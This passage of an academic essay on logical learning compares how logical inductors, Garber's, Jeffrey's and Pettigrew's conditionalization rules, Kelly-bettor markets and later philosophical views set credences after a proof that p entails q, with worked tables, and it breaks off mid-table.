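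The proof uses a trader that buys one share of φₙ when Pₙ(φₙ) falls below 1 − ε, for some small ε, and then waits until the deductive process has proved φₙ before it buys again. Each purchase eventually gains at least ε, and the trader never has more than about $1 at risk, so it would exploit the market if the price fell below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. (The full proof replaces the sudden decision to buy with a continuous one.) The trader waits because an unproved theorem is still false in some open worlds. If it kept buying without waiting, it might have ever more money in shares that could still turn out worthless, so its possible losses would have no limit.

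The same pattern holds for relations between sentences. If a program efficiently writes down pairs pₙ and qₙ, and pₙ entails qₙ in every pair, then any amount by which Pₙ(pₙ) exceeds Pₙ(qₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows, whether or not anyone has yet proved the nth implication. So if "if p then q" belongs to a family of similar implications, and the deductive process has already proved many of them, p may already be priced no higher than q before "if p then q" is proved, and the proof may then change the prices very little.

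A price can also be intermediate when there is no usable pattern. Suppose a tenth of certain very remote digits of pi are 7s, and no trader can find a better way to predict them than using that frequency. The price of the claim that the nth of these digits is a 7 then gets close to 0.1 by day n, which matches Dogramaci's credence of 1/10 in a digit that nobody has calculated. Once the deductive process settles the digit, the price moves towards 0 or 1.

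These results describe long sequences and do not fix the price of any single theorem on any particular day. If every φₙ is the same theorem, provability induction implies only that its price eventually approaches 1. The price might be 0.3 the day before the proof, and it need not jump to 1 when the proof is found.

### Where the prices settle

The *convergence* theorem states that for every sentence φ, the limit

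P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞

exists. This includes sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute.

Suppose the price of q fell below 0.4 infinitely often and also rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. If it bought on every low day, however, it might accumulate more shares before each rise than before the last, and its possible losses would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore design a trader that always holds between zero and one share. Its cash grows without limit if the price keeps swinging, so in a logical inductor the price must settle.

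The limiting prices obey the probability axioms. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1, and if p entails q, then P∞(p) ≤ P∞(q). The proofs use traders like the one that bought q and sold p. A sentence that the theory cannot prove has a limiting price below 1, even if the theory cannot refute it.

For any logical inductor over axioms strong enough to describe computations, no computable rule gives how long to wait for the prices to settle. Suppose a rule took any sentence φ and any margin ε and gave a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were provable. We could then decide whether any sentence φ was provable by searching at the same time for a proof of φ and for a margin ε and a day, later than the one given for that margin, on which the price was 1 − ε or less. If φ is provable, we eventually find the proof. If it is not, its price settles below 1, so we eventually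 find such a day. But no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it follows from such axioms, so the rule cannot exist.

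## Whether logical inductors follow any of these rules

In the toy market with three traders, the proof that p entails q moved the price of p from 0.6 to 0.504 and the price of q from 0.4 to 0.496. None of the earlier rules gives those numbers. But the toy market is not a logical inductor, so the comparison has to be based on what the logical induction criterion requires of every market that satisfies it.

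### Any prices on any one day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this *closure under finite perturbations*.

Suppose the two markets have the same prices from day 100 on, and some trader exploits the first. We can build a trader that exploits the second by copying the original, except that whenever the original would look up a price from before day 100, the copy uses the first market's price, written into its program as a constant. From day 100 on, the copy places the same orders at the same prices as the original. The values of their holdings therefore differ only by the results of the first 99 days, and that difference has a fixed limit. Since the original has limited losses and unlimited gains, the copy does too.

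When the deductive process adds "if p then q", we can replace that day's prices for p and q in any logical inductor with Pettigrew's 0.375 and 0.625, Jeffrey's 0.6 and 0.76, or Garber's 0.75 and 0.9, and the market will still be a logical inductor. We could even use 0.9 for p and 0.1 for q, which breaks every rule. So the criterion neither requires nor forbids any particular response to a single proof.

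A market that follows one rule for every proof can be exploitable, because the rule affects its prices on infinitely many days. Suppose a program efficiently writes down an endless list of pairs pₙ and qₙ in which pₙ always entails qₙ. On day n the market prices pₙ at 0.6 and qₙ at 0.4. When the process later proves the nth implication, the market deletes "pₙ and not-qₙ", and the price of pₙ falls to 0.375. A trader can sell a share of pₙ for 60 cents, buy it back for 37.5 cents, and then do the same with a later pair. It gains 22.5 cents each time and never has more than one share at risk, so it exploits the market.

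A market that always applied Jeffrey's first step would be just as easy to exploit, since a trader could buy qₙ at 40 cents and sell it at 76. Garrabrant and colleagues' *preemptive learning* theorem implies that a logical inductor's prices for such a sequence cannot keep lagging behind changes that always go in the same direction. They don't apply the theorem to rules for logical learning, but it follows that when every implication in a family holds, the prices adjust before the proofs arrive, so the rules would change them little.

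### Conditioning on a new axiom

In a market, the price of φ conditional on ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, as in ordinary probability theory. Garrabrant and colleagues cap this ratio at 1 because a single day's prices may be incoherent. For example, "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, which would make the ratio 12. They also set the conditional price to 1 when ψ costs nothing.

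"Logical Induction" proves that the conditional prices P₁(· | ψ), P₂(· | ψ), and so on form a logical inductor for the original axioms together with ψ. A market can also condition on one more sentence each day. Conditioning a logical inductor that has no axioms on the axioms of Peano arithmetic in this way gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

The proof uses bets that have an effect only if ψ is true. Suppose a market's prices match the credences in the common example, and let ψ be "if p then q", which costs 64 cents. "p and ψ" is equivalent to "p and q" and costs 24 cents, so the price of p conditional on ψ is 0.24/0.64 = 0.375. A trader buys one share of "p and ψ" for 24 cents and sells 0.375 shares of ψ, also for 24 cents, so it pays nothing overall. The results are:

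| | p true | p false |
|---|---|---|
| ψ true | gains 62.5 cents | loses 37.5 cents |
| ψ false | 0 | 0 |

If ψ is true, this is the same as having bought a share of p for 37.5 cents. Any trader that exploits the conditional prices can therefore use such bets to exploit the original ones. (The bets require the price of ψ to stay above some positive number. It does so on all but finitely many days if ψ is consistent with the axioms.)

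This result applies well to an agent who is told a new axiom. Suppose the existing axioms neither prove nor refute ψ, and on day 100 the agent accepts ψ on someone's authority. She can use the market's ordinary prices through day 99 and its prices conditional on ψ from day 100 on. Her prices then form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms, because logical inductors are closed under finite perturbations and only the first 99 days differ from the conditional prices.

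Her method differs slightly from textbook conditionalization because each day she conditions *that day's* prices, which continue to change as proofs arrive. If she instead calculated the conditional prices once, on day 100, and kept them forever, she would sell almost every later theorem for nothing, because a logical inductor gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences each day. A trader could then buy one new theorem a day from her and gain a dollar each time.

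The result implies much less about a theorem that the deductive process proves itself. If the process proves "if p then q" on day 100, the axioms already implied it, so adding it to them doesn't change what they imply. The conditional prices are then a logical inductor for the same axioms as the original prices. But the closure theorem relates two markets on the same day, so it doesn't show that the market's day-100 prices equal its day-99 prices conditional on "if p then q", as conditionalization would require.

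Conditioning also cannot settle the disagreement between Garber and Pettigrew. Let L be the arithmetical sentence that q can be derived from p in fewer than a million characters. If such a derivation exists, a finite search will find it, so the axioms prove L, and prices conditional on L are also a logical inductor for the same axioms. If the prices on some day match the table in the discussion of Garber's rule, the price of p is 0.75 conditional on L and 0.375 conditional on "if p then q". Both sequences of conditional prices satisfy the criterion, and they approach the same limit because L and "if p then q" both have a limiting price of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their theorems imply that the two rules disagree only about days on which the criterion permits any answer.

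### What the market expects of its own later prices

If an agent plans to conditionalize, her present credence equals the weighted average of her planned credences. In the Garber example, the agent has credence 0.2 that p implies q. She plans to have credence 0.75 in p if she learns that it does and 0.5625 if she learns that it does not. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.6, which is her present credence in p.

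A logical inductor has an analogous property. If its axioms are strong enough to describe computations, its language contains sentences about its own future prices. A trader can buy a tenth of a share in each of the sentences "the price of φ on day 200 will be above 0", "above 0.1", and so on up to "above 0.9". This bundle will be worth roughly the price of φ on day 200, and finer divisions make the approximation closer. The bundle's price today is the market's *expectation* of the later price.

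Garrabrant and colleagues prove the *no expected net update* theorem. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be any sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, and let f(n) be a suitable later day for each day n. The difference between the price of φₙ on day n and the market's expectation on day n of φₙ's price on day f(n) shrinks to 0 as n grows. A more general theorem, *expected future expectations*, extends this result to any quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms define.

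To see why the theorem holds, suppose φ costs 40 cents today and a bundle that will pay φ's day-200 price costs 50 cents. A trader buys φ and sells the bundle. On day 200 it sells φ at that day's price, which is what it owes on the bundle, so it keeps 10 cents whatever the price is. If such gaps recurred forever, the trader's gains would be unlimited.

This average is less exact than the conditionalizing agent's, since it holds only in the long run and can fail on any particular day. The conditionalizing agent also knows what she would believe after each possible result, but the market has no such plan and can't finish computing its future prices in time. Its weights come instead from its current prices for claims about those future prices, which it treats like claims about remote digits of pi.

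The theorem does constrain the earlier rules when a search for a derivation might fail. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs like p and q, a search finds a derivation in a fifth of them, and no efficient trader can tell which. If the market responds to each derivation by deletion, the price of p falls from 0.6 to 0.375. If the price stayed at 0.6 in the other cases, the average later price would be 0.555, below today's price. To keep the average at 0.6, p must rise to about 0.66, on average, when the search fails. Garber's rule instead requires p to fall to 0.5625 then. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss these rules. Their theorem is compatible with either one, but it excludes a market that responds to proofs and ignores failed searches.

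Requiring only that today's price equal the average of its possible later prices is weak, because a price that moved from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 on a coin toss would meet the requirement. A further theorem, *self-trust*, rules this out in the long run. Roughly, today's price for φ, conditional on its later price being above some threshold, must be at least that threshold. If a coin toss determined the later price, today's price for φ conditional on a rise above 0.55 would still be 0.5, which is below the threshold.

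A conditionalizing agent who will know her own later credences satisfies an exact version of this. Her present credence in φ, given that her later credence in φ will be 0.7, is 0.7. Huttegger calls the assumption that she will know her later credences "luminosity". A logical inductor cannot satisfy the exact version, because some sentences are about their own prices. Let φ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day 200 will be below 0.5". If that price is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, so the price of φ conditional on that outcome should be about 0, not 0.5.

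Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later price passes the threshold. Conditional on a later price extremely close to 0.5, the market prices φ at roughly 0.5. They also show that if each day has a sentence stating that its own price that day is below 0.8, the prices of these sentences approach 0.8, because no efficient trader can tell on which side of 0.8 the price will fall.

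### Representing one change as conditionalization

Perhaps an inductor's price changes are conditionalization on something that the market has no sentence for. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, studied how far Jeffrey's rule and its relatives extend ordinary conditioning, and they found the exact condition for representing a single change in this way. As Huttegger states it, a change from credences P to credences P′ comes from conditionalization in some larger space of possibilities exactly when there is a number B such that

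P′(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every world w.

The condition is necessary because conditioning on a statement E multiplies a world's credence by at most 1/P(E). It is sufficient because we can split each world w into two halves, one with weight P′(w)/B where an invented statement E is true, and one with the rest of P(w) where E is false. The halves where E is true have a total weight of 1/B, so conditioning on E multiplies their weights by B and yields P′.

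If there are finitely many worlds, such a B exists unless some world's credence rises from 0. The agent in the common example has positive credence in all four combinations of p and q, so any new credences pass the test. If she became certain, on a whim, that p and q are both false, we could represent this as conditionalization by inventing a statement in which she had credence 0.24 and supposing that she had learned it. So we learn almost nothing about whether a change was reasonable by calling it conditionalization.

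An inductor can fail even this easy test. Suppose its prices for p and q just after the proof were 0.504 and 0.496, as in the toy market. In each of the three remaining worlds, q is true if p is, so no weighting of those worlds makes p more probable than q. The theorem compares two probability functions, and no probability function gives these prices unless we bring back the world that the proof excluded. The inductor that prices everything at 0 on day 23 also fails the test when it recovers, because conditionalization cannot raise a credence from 0.

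The criterion requires a logical inductor to recover from a price of 0 on any sentence φ that the axioms do not refute. Suppose the price of φ sinks towards 0. A trader with a dollar can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but there is always an open world in which φ is true and every share is worth a dollar. The trader would exploit the market, so the price cannot converge to 0. By contrast, an agent who follows Pettigrew's rule and wrongly rules out every world where φ is true cannot recover. Neither the agent nor the logical inductor recovers if the deductive process lists a sentence that is not a theorem, because the criterion takes everything on that list as true.

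Huttegger's version of the test is much harder to pass. It requires an agent's present credences to be a weighted average of all the credences she might end up with. But a computable inductor with a fixed deductive process will have only one set of prices tomorrow, and other outcomes are possible only in the sense that the market has not yet computed which will occur. We can therefore apply the test only to the market's own expectations of its future prices, and the "no expected net update" theorem gives a long-run version of it.

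### Whether a rational change must be conditionalization

Richard Jeffrey came to think that rational changes in credence need not follow any rule of conditionalization, including the one named after him. He called this position *radical probabilism*. Its defenders start from a weakness in the sure-loss argument for conditionalization. In the discussion of Pettigrew's theorems, a bookmaker won money from an agent because he knew that she planned to move her 0.36 credence to "p and q", and so knew when choosing his first bets what she would later pay for another one. If neither of them can foresee her new credences, he does not know which bets to offer. So the argument shows only that someone who knows how she will update should plan to conditionalize. A person about to study a long proof often doesn't know what she will think afterwards.

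Whether an artificial agent's updates are predictable depends on the computing power of whoever is predicting them. The updates follow from the agent's program, so anyone with enough time to run it could predict them. A trader with far more computing power than efficient traders have could make unlimited money even from a logical inductor.

A defender of conditionalization can also describe any change as a response to the evidence that the credences have just moved to their new values, and then choose probabilities for that evidence that make Bayes' theorem give the right result. This is always possible when no credence rises from 0, as Diaconis and Zabell's construction shows. However, we can choose these probabilities only once we know the new credences, so the theorem does not help us find them. In the algorithm for a logical inductor, the traders' orders may balance at more than one set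 of prices, and the old prices do not determine which set the algorithm finds.

Radical probabilism removes some requirements on credences, but its defenders also want credences to settle down eventually, which conditionalization doesn't guarantee. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with credence 1/2 in each, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles her odds that the chance is 2/3, and each tail halves them. The numbers of heads and tails will almost certainly be equal infinitely often, and her credence that the chance is 2/3 will keep falling to 1/3 and rising to 2/3. The kind of trader that forces an inductor's prices to converge could profit from these swings forever. So an agent who conditionalizes on every toss may still fail the logical induction criterion.

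She could correctly reply that she had ruled out a fair coin, and that her credences would have converged if she had included it among her hypotheses. But no agent can be sure that her hypotheses include the truth, and a logical inductor's prices converge without that assumption. The convergence argument has its own weakness, because there is no guarantee that the price will rise again after the trader buys. An agent could therefore avoid every sure loss of this kind and still fail to converge.

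### A market that does follow Bayes' rule

The traders in an inductor can look like rival hypotheses that gain influence when they do well. In one simpler market, the comparison is exact. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied bettors who stake the fraction of their wealth recommended by the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose the market price of an event is m, and a bettor has credence c in it. If c is above m, he stakes the fraction (c − m)/(1 − m) of his wealth on the event. If c is below m, he bets against it by a matching formula. In both cases his wealth is multiplied by

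- c/m if the event happens;
- (1 − c)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

If the bettors' total wealth is 1, the price m is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth. We can then treat a bettor's share of the wealth as the prior probability that he is the one to trust, and his credence c as the probability of the event if he is. After the event happens, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of (share × c)/m that he is the one to trust, which equals his new share of the wealth.

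Such a market can therefore obey Garber's rule, although Beygelzimer and colleagues were not writing about logical learning. Suppose two bettors each have half the wealth and both have credence 0.6 in p. Let L again be the implication sentence. The first bettor has credence 0.3 in L and 0.8 in p conditional on L, while the second has 0.1 and 0.6. The price of L is 0.2. When someone proves L, the first bettor's share of the wealth rises to 0.5 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.75 and the second's falls to 0.25. If both conditionalize on L, the price of p becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, as in Garber's example. The same calculation works for any number of bettors, because the changes in wealth and the bettors' own updates together amount to conditionalizing the market's old prices on L.

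This depends on features that a logical inductor lacks. Each Kelly bettor has a credence in every statement he bets on, and the proof settles his bet on L. A trader in an inductor need not have credences. The one that sells p and buys q whenever p is more expensive assigns no probability to either. When the process proves "if p then q", that trader's holdings in p and q remain unsettled, and their value still differs from world to world. The proof changes how much its budget lets it trade, but its wealth has no single value that could serve as a posterior probability.

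*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) moves further from conditionalization. It considers agents who face a sequence of decisions, such as bets on digits of pi or games against other agents. Roughly, it requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and to follow those that predict high reward and turn out to be right. The paper proves that such agents learn to value random and pseudo-random lotteries at their expected reward. For example, they would come to value a bet that pays a dollar if a remote digit of pi is 7 at about 10 cents, much as a logical inductor does.

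In this theory, the agent trusts a hypothesis based on its record of rewards and does not need a prior credence in it. The requirement again concerns an endless series of decisions, so it seems to give no more guidance than the logical induction criterion to an agent who has just proved one theorem and must decide what to pay for one bet.

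## Whether the old credences settle the new ones

An agent who has just proved one theorem and must price one bet gets different advice from each rule. In the common example she starts with credences of 0.6 in p and 0.4 in q and discovers that p entails q. These are her new credences, and what she has to supply besides 0.6 and 0.4 to reach them:

| rule | p | q | further input |
|---|---|---|---|
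| Garber: conditionalize on "p ⊢ q" | 0.75 | 0.9 | a credence in "p ⊢ q", divided among the combinations of p and q |
| Jeffrey: move credence from "p and not-q" to "p and q" | 0.6 | 0.76 | a credence in "p and not-q" that reflects no evidence about q |
| Pettigrew: delete "p and not-q" | 0.375 | 0.625 | a credence in "p and not-q" |
| nearest coherent pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | a measure of distance and a list of the statements that count |
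| Dogramaci: reason from what she can know | any, if no higher than q | any, if no lower than p | a judgement about which credence has the better support |
| logical inductor | not fixed | not fixed | the traders' orders, budgets and holdings |

Garber's figures hold for only one way of dividing the agent's credence in the implication, and Jeffrey's are her credences before she reads the instrument. So under every rule, her new credences depend on more than her old credences in p and q. The views differ on whether her other prior opinions can determine the new credences, and on what she should do if she had no such opinions.

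### What 0.6 and 0.4 leave open

The 0.36 in "p and not-q" came from the assumption that she treated p and q as independent. Suppose we drop it and call her credence in that combination b. The axioms then give her 0.6 − b in "p and q", b − 0.2 in "not-p and q" and 0.6 − b in "neither". None of these can be negative, so b can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Deleting "p and not-q" gives

P′(p) = (0.6 − b)/(1 − b) and P′(q) = 0.4/(1 − b).

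| b | her earlier opinion | deletion: p, q | Jeffrey's first step: p, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | q is never true without p | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 0.36 | p and q are independent | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.6, 0.76 |
| 0.5 | p and q tend to exclude each other | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| 0.6 | exactly one of p and q is true | 0, 1 | 0.6, 1 |

So an agent who deletes can end with any credence in p from 0.5 down to 0, and any credence in q from 0.5 up to 1. Deletion gives a sensible result in the last row, because if she was certain that p and q exclude each other, finding that p entails q refutes p. Jeffrey's first step works badly there, because it raises her credence in "p and q" from 0 to 0.6, which no conditionalization could do.

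Garber's rule allows the widest range of new credences. For any positive numbers x, y and z that add up to 1, the agent can give "p ⊢ q" a small credence ε and divide it into εx on "p and q", εy on "not-p and q" and εz on "neither". If ε is small enough, these amounts fit inside her present credences in the three combinations, which are all positive when p and q are independent. Learning "p ⊢ q" then takes her to x, y and z exactly. Garber's rule can therefore lead to any pair of credences in which p has less than q, which is nearly everything that Dogramaci's norm permits. The two views differ in that Garber's agent has already chosen one of these pairs, provided that she divided her credence beforehand.

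### When she had never thought of the implication

Few people have a credence in an implication before they think of it. A physicist may have read p in a journal and q in a laboratory manual without asking whether one follows from the other. She can still respond sensibly when she sees the derivation, as Staffel's spectator at the motor race does when she hears about the fuel. But the physicist has no earlier conditional credence that determines which response is right.

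*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) covers the general case of a decision maker who comes to conceive of new events. It calls her an "extended Bayesian" if some extension of her old credences to the larger set of events yields her new credences by conditionalization. If "p ⊢ q" is the new event, the calculation with x, y and z shows that such an extension exists for almost any new credences that respect the entailment. She therefore qualifies whether her new credences are 0.9 in p and 0.95 in q or 0.05 in p and 0.1 in q.

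Superconditioning constrains her more if she plans ahead. Pettigrew's rule doesn't require her to have a credence in "p ⊢ q", but it does require her present credences to be a weighted average of her planned ones, so her plan can commit her to opinions about the implication that she never formed. Suppose she is about to look for a derivation and plans to adopt Garber's result if she finds one. Her credence in "p and q" would then rise from 0.24 to 0.75, so the weight on finding a derivation can be at most 0.24/0.75, or 0.32.

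This only partly replaces the missing prior. Plans that end with a credence of 0.375, 0.6 or 0.75 in p can all be superconditioning plans, so the agent still has to choose one. If she comes across a proof she wasn't looking for, she had no plan for it. Huttegger considers whether superconditioning is too permissive in general. Someone who conditionalizes in the ordinary way can ask whether she was right to accept the statement she learned, but the statements in a superconditioning model may be mathematical artifacts that correspond to no evidence. He therefore treats the existence of such a model as necessary for genuine learning, but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

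*Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025) defends a general principle that might fill the gap, Brian Skyrms's proposal that an agent who learns something outside her original set of possibilities should extend the set and conditionalize there. The defence covers only agents who have no information about the outcomes and so start by dividing their credence evenly. There are eight ways for p, q and "p ⊢ q" to be true or false, and the modus ponens condition removes one. Of the remaining seven, p is true in three and q in four, so for such an agent, learning "p ⊢ q" takes p from 3/7 to 1/3 and q from 4/7 to 2/3. But before she thought of the implication, she had four possibilities and a credence of 1/2 in p, which fell to 3/7 merely because she considered a new question. And the defence does not cover someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, because she has not divided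 her credence evenly.

A different difficulty with choosing the smallest change, according to *Updating Probabilities*, is that it rarely agrees with conditionalizing in a richer space that includes what the agent might have learned. When the smallest change is measured in the Kullback–Leibler sense, the two methods rarely agree except where the problem reduces to Jeffrey conditionalization. *Updating Probabilities* also reports a theorem that Teddy Seidenfeld published in 1986, which shows that, under weak conditions, the methods cannot agree when the agent learns the probability of one statement given another.

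The common example shows why. Suppose the agent calculates that p makes q 90 per cent likely, when she had thought it was 40 per cent. The smallest change lowers her credence in p from 0.6 to about 0.46. If she instead calculates 10 per cent, her credence in p falls to about 0.54. Every result except the 40 per cent she started with lowers her credence in p. Someone who planned to update this way would expect to lose confidence in p by calculating, so her present credence could not be an average of her planned ones. The rule gives her a new credence without a prior, but she could have predicted that this credence would be too low.

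Another response draws on a view developed by Sarah Moss and discussed by Huttegger. On this view, a person's credences at any time should come from conditionalizing an underlying prior on the evidence she has then, so today's credences need not come from yesterday's. Huttegger shows that two successive sets of credences can share a prior in this way exactly when each of them passes Diaconis and Zabell's test against that prior. With finitely many worlds, the test forbids only raising a credence from 0, so she may be certain of a statement at one time and certain of its negation later. That would suit a listener who was convinced by Wiles's first proof and then heard about the error. But to use the view for logical learning, we would still have to specify an underlying prior that covers "p ⊢ q".

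### The reasoning needed to apply the rule

Suppose the agent has every prior that Garber's rule calls for. To find her new credence in p, she divides 0.15 by 0.2. She may have to work out that this comes to 0.75, which is a truth of arithmetic. If working it out counts as a logical discovery, she should conditionalize on the sentence "0.15/0.2 = 0.75". For that she needs her credences conditional on this sentence, and finding them takes more arithmetic. The regress stops only if at some point she reasons her way to an answer and accepts it without treating it as something to update on. So a theory that treats all logical learning as conditionalization relies on some logical learning that it doesn't cover.

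An astronomer who conditionalizes on the results of an eclipse has to do arithmetic to work out her new credences. Bayesians ignore that arithmetic without much harm, but ignoring it is harder to justify in a theory of logical learning, which is meant to describe people who have not yet done the calculation.

The best reply is that conditionalization is a standard for judging the result, not a description of how the agent gets there. If her earlier credences imply 0.75 for p, she complies by ending at 0.75, whether she did the division, looked it up or relied on trained intuition. Skyrms suggested how conditionalization might also describe the process. In a model of his that Huttegger discusses, an automaton conditionalizes at the level of its machine language, though its engineer cannot describe its changes in probability as conditionalizing on anything. People might do something similar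 below the level of conscious thought.

The reply stops the regress but makes the rule less useful to the agent, since she cannot follow a standard before she has calculated what it requires. Yablo (2026) makes a related complaint about empirical learning in *Fine-Grained Evidence*. He regards an update rule as a tool for governing oneself, so it recommends only the credences we would adopt by following it. In his view, being able to fit Bayes's rule to a good result afterwards does not support the rule. The reply also assumes that there is a right answer to judge the result against. We have one only if the agent had divided her credence in "p ⊢ q" beforehand, in which case 0.75 is right and 0.7 is wrong.

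### Learning how a statement is true

Conditionalization is rigid, and Yablo's main aim in his January 2026 preprint is to defend updates that are not rigid. His argument relies on *truthmakers*, the facts that make a statement true. For example, "A or B" might be true because of A, B, or both, and someone who learns that it is true may also get a hint about which of these makes it true.

In his example, Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and a spectator learns that at least one landed heads. She might learn it from a sign held up behind a curtain, which announces only that it is not the case that neither did. Or she might see the left-hand coin land heads without being able to tell whose it is, while a curtain hides the other:

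| how she learns it | Al's coin heads | Betty's coin heads | both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the sign | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| by seeing one coin | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Conditionalizing on "at least one coin landed heads" gives the row for the sign. When she sees a coin, her credence in two heads, given at least one, goes from 1/3 to 1/2, so rigidity fails. Yablo's alternative is *active conditioning*. The spectator divides her credence over the facts that the event may have presented to her, and takes the average

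P′(H) = Σ P′(the event presented f) × P(H | the event presented f),

where f ranges over those facts.

A defender of conditionalization will answer that the spectator who sees a coin has learned that the left-hand coin landed heads, not just that at least one did. Conditionalizing on this also gives 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, since the left-hand coin is equally likely to be Al's or Betty's. Yablo thinks such evidence would generally be too complicated for anyone to state, let alone to have prior credences about. He may be right about hazy glimpses, but the evidence in this example is easy to state, so we don't need a new rule to handle it.

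We should expect active conditioning on the conditional "if p then q" to give the ordinary Bayesian result, not Jeffrey's, although Jeffrey's first step looks at first like an update of Yablo's kind. The conditional is true if p is false or if q is true. An agent who updates in the ordinary Bayesian way deletes "p and not-q", which treats these two possibilities alike and raises her credences in not-p and in q from 0.4 to 0.625. An agent who follows Jeffrey leaves not-p at 0.4 and raises q to 0.76, as if she had been given a hint that the conditional is true because q is. A derivation gives no such hint, because it shows that the conditional holds without showing whether p is false or q is true, much as the sign shows that one of the coins landed heads without showing which.

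Yablo doesn't discuss logical discovery, and his theory is not well suited to it. He identifies a truthmaker with the set of possible worlds in which it obtains. An implication holds in all possible worlds, so every implication would have the same truthmaker, and the agent could not learn anything about *how* p entails q. The theory does let logically equivalent statements support different things, even for a hearer who knows they are equivalent. If a doctor reports that an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken", Yablo thinks that the patient may raise her credence in a fracture from 0.5 to 0.75, because the doctor might have seen one. On hearing only "sprained", she would have kept it at 0.5.

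So a defender of Jeffrey's step needs another explanation of why it is not rigid, and Garber's framework has one. The agent learned the implication "p ⊢ q", not just the conditional. If the agent thinks "p ⊢ q" equally likely whether p is true or false, Jeffrey's step is ordinary conditionalization on that sentence and so is rigid with respect to it. Whether a change is rigid depends on which statements we consider. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) gives the extreme case, in which every world has positive credence and we count each world as a separate case. Any new credences then come from the old ones by Jeffrey conditionalization.

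### Whether there was anything to learn

All of this assumes that the agent had credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and then acquired something new. Schwarz's 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience* casts doubt on both assumptions. He points out that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe people saying "I don't know", miscounting their change and losing at chess, but we don't directly observe that they have credences below 1 in necessary truths.

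Some of these cases involve ignorance about words. Schwarz might say, while walking around in a T-shirt, that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he is missing a fact about the Fahrenheit scale. Someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means is in the same position when asked whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces. Facts about words are contingent, so a person can have ordinary credences in them and conditionalize as usual.

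The hard cases are different because no single step of the explanation is new to the person. Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. At no point could she have said, "I didn't know that." A chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves likewise already knows how each piece can move. Schwarz concludes that people in such cases have the information but have not put it into a form they can use.

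Schwarz doesn't think that impossible worlds help. If the player gave some credence to a world in which his move was safe, it is unclear what that world would be like. The opponent's bishop must be able to move in it, because the player never doubted that it could. Schwarz finds it more promising to divide a person's information into fragments, as Elga and Rayo do, but still too crude, since people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight.

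If he is right about the common example, the proof gave the agent no new information, so she had no new statement to conditionalize on and was not missing a prior for one. Her 0.6 in p and 0.4 in q also can't both be credences in the standard sense, because no probability function assigns those values when p entails q. They would describe how she bets when she thinks about p and q separately. Her new credences should then be whatever her information supports once she has put it together, and the old numbers may be a poor guide to that. This is easy to accept for the three steps that Schwarz's daughter followed, but harder for Fermat's Last Theorem, where it would mean that for centuries anyone who accepted the axioms already had the information.

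The strategy of explaining logical ignorance by ignorance about words and by fragmented belief goes back to Robert Stalnaker. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that it fails. Schwarz also thinks it is not enough, but he wants a better account of how people store and retrieve information. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal offer one in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*. On their account, a person believes something if she is disposed to use an algorithm that, in the circumstances normal for that belief, leads her to act on it in time. Chip can believe that the security code on his card is 107 without believing that it is the 28th prime number, because he can quickly answer a question about the first but not the second. They also observe that recording a chess position takes about 133 bits and recording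 whether there is a forced checkmate takes only one, yet the checkmate is far harder to find, because the player is short of time rather than storage.

On this account, a proof gives the agent a quicker way to act on what follows from p. But the theory concerns belief, not degrees of confidence, so it gives no credence for p or q. Whether she learned anything may also depend partly on how finely we distinguish contents. Williamson (2025), in *The Content of Legal Evidence*, argues that the boundary between old and new evidence depends on this, and that considerations of computation favour fine distinctions. If we draw them, Schwarz's daughter learned something new after all, but that would not settle how confident our agent should be in p.

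### What would settle it

Imagine a field with 1,000 pairs of statements like p and q, in which experts gave each pair credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and saw no connection. Suppose that the experts were well calibrated, so that the truth values came out in the proportions of the common example. Later it emerges that in 200 of the pairs the theory entails the prediction. The right credence in p then depends on where those 200 pairs fall:

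| | all pairs | entailments, field 1 | entailments, field 2 | entailments, field 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 240 | 75 | 120 | 150 |
| p and not-q | 360 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not-p and q | 160 | 50 | 32 | 30 |
| neither | 240 | 75 | 48 | 20 |
| share with p true | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
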